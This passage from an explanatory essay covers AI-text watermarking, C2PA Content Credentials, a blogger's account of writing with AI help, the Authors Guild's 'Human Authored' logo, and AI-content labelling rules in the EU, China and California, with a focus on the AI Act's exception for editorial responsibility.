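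A missing mark is much harder to interpret than a detected one. AI text may have no detectable mark because it came from another company's model or an older version of Claude, because it is too short, or because someone rewrote it. Anthropic says that a missing mark does not mean a text was made without AI. Detectors such as Pangram need no key and cover more models, but they do not prove that a person wrote a text either.

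A watermark may be more useful for studying many texts than for judging one. Someone with the key could use it to estimate how many abstracts in a field Claude helped write, instead of relying on word frequencies, as He and Bu did. But the estimate would not separate translation from other kinds of help, and it would miss abstracts written with other models.

Readers also have to trust whoever runs the test, much as the heart patient relies on the cardiologist's testimony. Aaronson explained on AXRP that a company could publish its key so that anyone could check a text, but people could then adjust a text until the test no longer detected the mark, or put the mark on something the model never wrote. If the key stays secret, only the company and those it authorises can check. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked what would happen if the police wanted to know whether a company's model had written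 a letter that helped terrorists. The company would have a strong motive to answer no. Aaronson wanted a scheme in which anyone could check for the mark but only the company could add it. At the time, he did not know how to build one.

### What a Content Credential records

When Claude creates certain kinds of file, such as a PNG or JPEG image, Anthropic attaches a different kind of mark called a Content Credential, which is a signed record in the file's metadata. It follows an open standard from the non-profit Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which cameras and photo-editing software also use. Anyone can read the credential with a free checker, whereas access to the watermark is restricted.

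According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a credential can record which tool created, cropped, translated or published a file, when it did so, and whether AI was involved. Each record has three parts (C2PA, 2025): assertions, which are statements about the file; a claim, which links these statements to the signer; and a signature, which binds the parts together. One assertion must contain a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If somebody changes the file, the code no longer matches.

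The signature proves that the holder of a particular signing key made the record, and that nobody has altered the record or the file since. It does not prove that the record is true, and C2PA states that credentials are not a judgment of truth. A checker can find a credential "valid", meaning intact, or "trusted", meaning that the signer is also on C2PA's list of approved signers. If Dr Lind, the sleep researcher, had Claude draw a chart from her data, and a typing error had turned 40 sleepless nurses into 400, the chart's credential would still be both valid and trusted.

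PDF and Office documents can have credentials, but these are attached to the file, so a paragraph copied into an email loses them. Claude's text watermark survives copying because it consists of the words themselves.

To get around this, version 2.3 of the C2PA standard added a method for plain text that turns each byte of the record into one of 256 Unicode characters that do not show on the screen. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, object that this breaks the rules for using those characters. The documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a program that implements the method, describes the method as a last resort for embedding the record. Claude doesn't use this method. Anthropic says that Claude's watermark adds nothing to the text and uses no hidden characters.

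### Whether a person or publisher can sign

Since version 2.0 of the C2PA standard, the ordinary signature has represented a machine, which C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* describes as typically an application, service or piece of hardware. A photograph therefore carries the camera's signature, and a chart made by Claude carries Anthropic's, not Dr Lind's.

People and organisations can optionally add their own signatures, and C2PA recommends a separate specification for this from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024) lets someone prove that they control a digital identity and record their role in making the file. A news organisation can sign with its own certificate, while an individual can use a service that collects and verifies evidence of who they are, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAWG identity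 assertions*. Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) describe this as "Two responsible parties, two signatures". The tool is responsible for the record of edits and AI use, and the named person or organisation is responsible for the context and for statements about who was involved.

People can prove their identity and role in a text without endorsing its content. A translator may sign a speech she finds appalling to show that the translation is hers. The working group also seems to treat endorsement separately, since DIF's *Creator Assertions* lists an "endorsement assertion" as a different project from the identity assertion.

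A publisher's signature comes much closer to endorsement. A newspaper endorses an article by publishing it, and its signature would prove that it did so. That would help readers who come across a forged article under the paper's name, and it would make it hard for the paper to deny publishing something embarrassing. But signing an article doesn't check its accuracy. If the Chicago Sun-Times had signed its summer supplement, readers would have had excellent evidence that the paper published it, but the signature would not have revealed that ten of the books in it did not exist.

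### A blog post that began in a notebook

Kerstin Cable, in *AI-generated content, trust and authorship*, gives an unusually full account of how she wrote the post it appears in. Cable works in the University of Kent's AI team, and English is not her first language. She describes ten steps:

1. She researched the subject and wrote a first draft by hand in a paper notebook.
2. She uploaded photographs of her notes to ChatGPT Edu and asked it to type them up without changing a word.
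3. She corrected its misreadings and connected thoughts that she had written out of order.
4. She asked for copy-editing in the university's house style, and approved or rejected each suggestion.
5. She asked it to check her arguments and logic as an editor would.
6. She worked through its criticisms, made small edits and added a new conclusion.
7. She asked for a second round of criticism and edited the text again.
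8. She had it suggest clearer versions of the occasional sentence, and used those she thought were better.
9. She asked a human colleague to read the article.
10. She edited it once more, then had ChatGPT summarise it to see whether her main points came across.

Anthropic's detector would find no watermark in Cable's post, because she did not use Claude. If she had followed the same steps with Claude, and Claude had chosen 60 words of a 1,200-word post, the average score would have risen from 0.500 to 0.501, using the same invented figures as before. That is less than half a standard deviation and impossible to tell from chance. If she had instead written the post in another language and had Claude translate it, the average would have been 0.520, more than seven standard deviations above 0.500.

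Yet the AI would have contributed less to the argument of the translated post than to that of the version she actually wrote. In the actual version, it criticised her reasoning twice, and she added a conclusion while working through its comments. That help would leave no watermark unless she also used the AI's wording, so the watermark would be strongest in the translated post.

| | Who chose the words | Who did what | Whom to ask about an error |
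|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, if she had used Claude | Perhaps some sign of AI, if Claude chose enough of them | Not shown | Not shown |
| Byline | Not shown | Not shown | Cable |
| Process account | Mostly Cable, with occasional sentences from ChatGPT | Ten steps, including AI criticism of the argument | Cable |

A byline used to be better evidence of who chose the words, and Cable thinks readers have become too ready to doubt it. A few dashes can now make them distrust an article that someone researched carefully. She therefore deliberately left some imperfections in the post to show that the thinking was her own. That is understandable, but anyone can leave in a clumsy sentence or ask a chatbot to write one. Her account is more persuasive than the imperfections because it is specific, and a photograph of the handwritten notes supports its first step.

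Even so, readers learn less about how the post was checked than about how it was written. Cable says that working on paper helped her read her sources more thoroughly, and she checked the transcription against her notes. But she does not say whether she went back to the sources after the AI suggested changes, or whether her colleague looked anything up. Readers who doubt the post's claim that Anthropic watermarks more than the EU's code of practice requires cannot check it from the ten steps. They would have to look up the code or ask Cable.

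She would presumably agree that she was responsible for answering the question. She writes that a human "HAS TO be responsible" for whether what AI generates is good and true, and she compares an author who uses AI to a politician who reads out an elegant speech written by somebody else. Her byline makes her responsible in this sense, and she would be just as responsible if she had left out the ten steps.

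### The Human Authored certification

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, offers a logo that marks human writing rather than AI writing. Authors may put this "Human Authored" logo on a book if they declare that a person wrote the text. The Guild allows minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling and grammar. It relies on the author's word and does not need to test the manuscript.

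The certification and the watermark both concern a book's origin, but the certification rests on the author's word and the watermark is statistical evidence. A watermark appears whether or not the author wants it to, so it can reveal AI use that the author hoped to hide, but it can never establish that AI was absent. Only someone who knows how the book was written can vouch for that, and the author does so by signing the certification. The reader then also has a definite promise from a named person who would be embarrassed if it proved false, which a watermark can't provide.

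The promise depends on the author's honesty and memory, and on what the author counts as a minor use of AI. If Cable's post were a book, the transcription and copy-editing would probably cause little trouble, but she would have to decide whether the occasional sentence from ChatGPT was still a minor use. Another author who had done the same things might decide differently.

The Guild could occasionally use a watermark to test such a promise. If a detector found Claude's watermark throughout three chapters of a certified novel, the Guild would have good reason to ask the author for an explanation. The Guild would learn little if the detector found no watermark.

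A truthful certificate gives many readers of novels what they want, since they care whether a person wrote the words. Readers of a history book also need its sources to be real. A historian could write every sentence without AI and still invent the sources, as Jayson Blair did at the New York Times, and the book would qualify for the logo.

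## The EU's labelling rule and its exception for editorial responsibility

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text because of Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Under paragraph 2, companies that provide generative AI must make its output detectable by machine. Under paragraph 4, anyone who uses AI professionally to produce a text that informs the public on a matter of public interest must label it as AI-generated. They can leave out the label if people have properly reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

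Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but providers had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market. Publishers need not label texts they published before 2 August, but they must label an older AI text if they publish it now.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower of the two. A media group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a small publisher with a turnover of €1 million up to €30,000.

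### Marks for machines and the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets Article 50. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but national authorities will probably follow them.

A provider must mark its output and offer a way to detect the mark. The duty covers text, images, audio and video, but not computer code or standard editing such as grammar correction. The Commission also counts AI translation as exempt, so if Claude translated a philosopher's paper from German, the translation would carry a watermark that the law does not require. This supports the claim in Kerstin Cable's blog post that Anthropic watermarks more than the EU asks for.

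According to the guidelines, the marking duty concerns how content was produced, not who created it, and providers should not process information about the creator in order to mark the content. The Commission's reason is data protection.

The AI Act does not prescribe a marking technique. Companies that want more detailed instructions can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary document by independent experts. The Commission judged the Code adequate on 8 July, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed that judgement the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The European Commission's list of signatories (2026) shows that 266 organisations had signed at least one of the Code's two sections by 18 November. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have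 signed the section for providers.

Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow the Code. Companies that haven't signed must show in some other way that they comply with Article 50, and can expect more questions. However, Garina (2026) cautions in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that signing does not guarantee compliance, because the authorities still decide whether a company has met the article's requirements.

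Under the Code, providers need not watermark text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Shorter texts contain too few word choices for a watermark to be even minimally reliable, though the experts expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. For longer plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, a watermark is enough, because plain text cannot carry metadata. A PDF or Word document also needs digitally signed metadata. Until the technology is more reliable, providers may let only verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators, use their plain-text detectors. Anthropic's limits on access to its detector are therefore compatible with the Code.

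An AI-written storm warning could easily be shorter than 200 tokens and so have no watermark. A publisher may still have to label it visibly, because the 200-token threshold applies only to watermarks.

### Which texts need a label

The labelling duty falls on what the AI Act calls a deployer, a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. People who use AI only for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, so a hobbyist's blog does not need labels. A newspaper's journalists are not separate deployers either, because the newspaper is responsible for how they use AI at work.

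The text must be available to a fairly large and indefinite number of readers, which rules out private letters and internal memos. It must also communicate knowledge, opinions or facts on something that merits public debate, such as politics, public health or science. The European Commission's examples include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision and a lifestyle article that compares how diets affect a disease. Fantasy novels and news summaries that a chatbot writes for a single user do not count.

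Readers must be able to see the label without clicking. Deployers can use one of the EU's free icons, which read "AI generated" or "AI modified", and place it near the headline. The Code describes disclosure as "not aimed at providing individuals with information about the trustworthiness of the content".

### When a publisher can leave out the label

A publisher qualifies for the exception only if the text has had human review or editorial control, and if a person or body holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

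The Commission defines human review as one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examining the substance of the text and at least checking the facts. Academic peer review can qualify, though presumably not if the referee judged only the argument and checked no references. Under the Commission's definition, editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief actually uses their authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including whether its sources are trustworthy.

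Checking spelling and grammar is not enough for the exception, because it can miss false statements. Peter LoDuca's check for style and grammar in *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, missed the invented cases. The Commission also rejects automated review, quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the content, and an editorial policy that is not applied in practice.

The exception also lapses if AI substantively changes the text after the editor has approved it, because nobody has examined the version that readers see. This applies even if a journalist wrote the original without AI.

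Whoever holds editorial responsibility has ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including its review. The responsible party can be an individual, an editorial board or a publishing company. The Commission wants that party's identity and contact details to be public and easy to find, to support public accountability and trust.

### Three texts

Suppose a local newspaper uses an AI system to summarise a reporter's article about the town council's decision to close a swimming pool. The editor checks the summary against the article, confirms the closing date in the council's minutes and approves the summary. The newspaper's publisher holds editorial responsibility, and its contact details are on the website. The summary therefore needs no label. If the editor had only glanced at the same summary before approving it, it would need one.

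The Commission gives unreviewed AI-generated articles about EU policy on a website as an example of text that does not qualify for the exception. Giving an editor's name and address would not change this, because that would meet only the second condition, and neither would having another AI system check the articles. The website must label the articles, but once it has done so, it has complied with paragraph 4 even if they contain mistakes.

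In the third case, a health magazine publishes an article on sleeping pills. A pharmacist checks the doses, the editor approves the text, and the production desk then has an AI system cut it by a third and make it livelier. The magazine must label the article. Reviewing the new version would presumably restore the exception, though the guidelines do not cover this.

If the AI had only corrected a few commas, the magazine would still qualify for the exception. But an editor cannot assume that an AI asked for corrections will make only corrections, as Abdulhai and colleagues showed with student essays. The rule about late changes therefore covers a stage when staff may feel the checking is over but serious errors can still enter a text, as they did in Deloitte's report.

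### The case for the exception

Under the exception, whether someone takes responsibility for a text matters more than whether AI wrote it. Being told that AI wrote a summary is of little use to a reader who wants to know whether the swimming pool closes in June or July. The reader benefits more if somebody has checked the date and the newspaper will correct any mistake. Experiments also suggest that labels that mention only AI do little to help readers tell accurate texts from inaccurate ones.

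Altay and Gilardi found that people believe a headline less if it has an unexplained AI label, so labels can cost publishers money. If every text written with AI needed a label, a newspaper that checked its summaries would lose as much trust as one that didn't. The exception for editorial responsibility gives publishers a reason to check. For example, if a label costs a publisher €200 per article in lost readers and a proper review costs €120, the publisher saves €80 by paying for the review.

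The exception could also make the label more informative. Suppose a news site publishes 100 articles written with AI and reviews 60 of them. If it labelled all 100, a labelled article would have a 60% chance of having been reviewed. With the exception, an honest site can label only the 40 it has not reviewed. Readers who take the label to mean that no journalist checked the article, as Altay and Gilardi's participants seem to have done, would then be right. But the icon refers only to AI, so readers who interpret it less suspiciously would not learn that the article was unreviewed.

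### What readers of an unlabelled text cannot see

Readers cannot tell how an unlabelled article was produced. A person may have written it, or an AI system may have written it and somebody reviewed the output. It may also be an unreviewed AI text whose publisher broke the rule or decided that the subject was not a matter of public interest.

A missing label does not show that an article was reviewed either, because the rule does not require anyone to review human writing. Suppose the same site also publishes 100 articles that people wrote without AI, and somebody checks half of them. Of the 160 unlabelled articles, 110 have been checked, or about 69%. If every AI article had a label, 60% of the labelled articles would have been checked, which is only a little lower. The 69% also assumes that the site never omits a required label.

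Some readers want to know a text's origin for its own sake, and most respondents to the Trusting News survey wanted journalists to disclose AI use. Such readers may care most about the origin of opinion pieces, which people read partly to learn how a particular person thinks. Yet under the exception, a newspaper could publish an unlabelled opinion piece that AI wrote for a government minister, so long as an editor had checked it properly. Defenders of the exception can reply that readers already accept ministers' speechwriters, but many readers would feel misled by an unlabelled personal essay that AI wrote.

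Publishers are also the first to judge whether their own review was good enough. Authorities can investigate, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to them. But readers will have difficulty finding grounds when they cannot see whether AI was used and usually cannot test for a watermark. A journalist or researcher with access to a detector could find a watermark in an unlabelled article and ask the publisher who had reviewed it.

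The publisher might have no record that it reviewed a particular text. Media companies already subject to editorial standards may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories of the Code must name whoever has editorial responsibility and describe their review staff and procedures, but they do not have to document the review of each text. The experts may have wanted to spare small publishers paperwork and protect the independence of newsrooms. Still, an authority examining a suspicious article might find a sensible policy but no evidence that anyone had followed it.

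This seems a more serious weakness than the missing label, because the incentive to review depends on enforcement. In the earlier example, the publisher saved €80 by paying for a review instead of using a label. It would save another €120 by doing neither. Even if the penalty for each such article were €30,000, the maximum for a publisher with a turnover of €1 million, cheating would still be profitable if the chance of getting caught were below 0.4%. Recording in the publishing system who checked the facts, and when, would make cheating riskier without stigmatising reviewed work with a label.

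The public details about editorial responsibility are also easy to miss. The Commission does not let publishers put an AI label in their terms of use, because people often do not read them. But it lets publishers identify the person or body with editorial responsibility in a website's terms and conditions. This matters less than hiding a label would, because a reader who has found an error will probably look for that name. A link beside the article would be better and easy to add.

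The exception can ensure that there is somebody to complain to about a mistake, but any compensation for someone who relied on it depends on other laws, such as those on defamation. Article 50's fines are for failing to mark or label, not for getting a fact wrong. The European Media Freedom Act, another EU law, defines editorial responsibility as effective control over what a media service publishes, whether or not national law makes anyone liable for that content. The Commission wants this concept and the one in Article 50 interpreted consistently, though it treats them as distinct.

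The labelling rule can still fail when a text passes through several companies. The duty to label falls on the deployer, meaning whoever had authority over the use of AI, and the Commission does not count a business as a deployer if it only distributes what others made. If the Chicago Sun-Times had published its summer supplement in Europe, it could have argued that Marco Buscaglia was the deployer, since he used AI without telling the companies above him. It could also have argued that a list of holiday reading is not a matter of public interest. The Commission recommends that deployers use contracts to keep labels attached as a text is passed on, but that would not have helped with a freelancer who never disclosed his AI use.

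### China and California

China and the American state of California also require companies to mark AI-generated content. Neither has built its rules around editorial responsibility.

| | Who must act | What they must mark | Whether anyone must answer for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, since August 2026 | AI providers, and people or organisations that use AI professionally | Machine-readable marks on text, images, audio and video; visible labels on deepfakes and some published text | Only if a publisher relies on the exception, which requires fact-checking and a party with editorial responsibility |
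| China, since September 2025 | AI services, online platforms, and users who post AI content | Visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content, including text | Not under the labelling rules |
| California, since August 2026 | Large AI providers, joined by large platforms in 2027 and makers of cameras and recorders in 2028 | Images, video and audio, but not text | No |

The last column covers only the rules on marking and labelling. Other laws in all three places may make someone liable for a false text.

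China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025 (Inside Privacy, *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*, 2025) and involve more people than the EU's do. AI services must add the labels, and users who post AI content must declare it (Loeb & Loeb, *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1*, 2025). Platforms must also check whether uploads are AI-generated and tag them (China Economic Review, *China enforces AI content labelling rules*). The authorities have begun to enforce the rules. In April, the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered three services owned by ByteDance to label AI content properly, according to Claw Times (2026), which cites Reuters.

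California's AI Transparency Act would not affect any of the three texts above, because it doesn't apply to text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that providers must embed a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer the public a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. In August, the act applied to AI systems with more than a million monthly users, but legislators were considering SB 1000, which would remove this threshold and the option of a visible disclosure. These details may have changed since then, because the governor's deadline for signing bills passed on 30 September (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

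The Californian law has much the same aim as the EU's labels. Its co-author, Senator Josh Becker, said the goal is to give people better information, not "to tell people what to believe", according to his office's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). Chinese regulators want to know more about the people involved. Yu Yonghe, an official at the Cyberspace Administration, has written that labels help establish who generated a piece of content as well as whether AI made it, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). The EU, by contrast, keeps information about the creator out of its machine-readable marks.

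China also has an exception to visible labelling, but it depends on records rather than review. A service may give content without a visible label to users who ask for it, if it has explained their duties in a user agreement and keeps the relevant logs for at least six months, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*. These logs could help the authorities trace whoever requested an unlabelled text, but they would not show whether that person had checked it, and they would be of little use to a reader who found a mistake.
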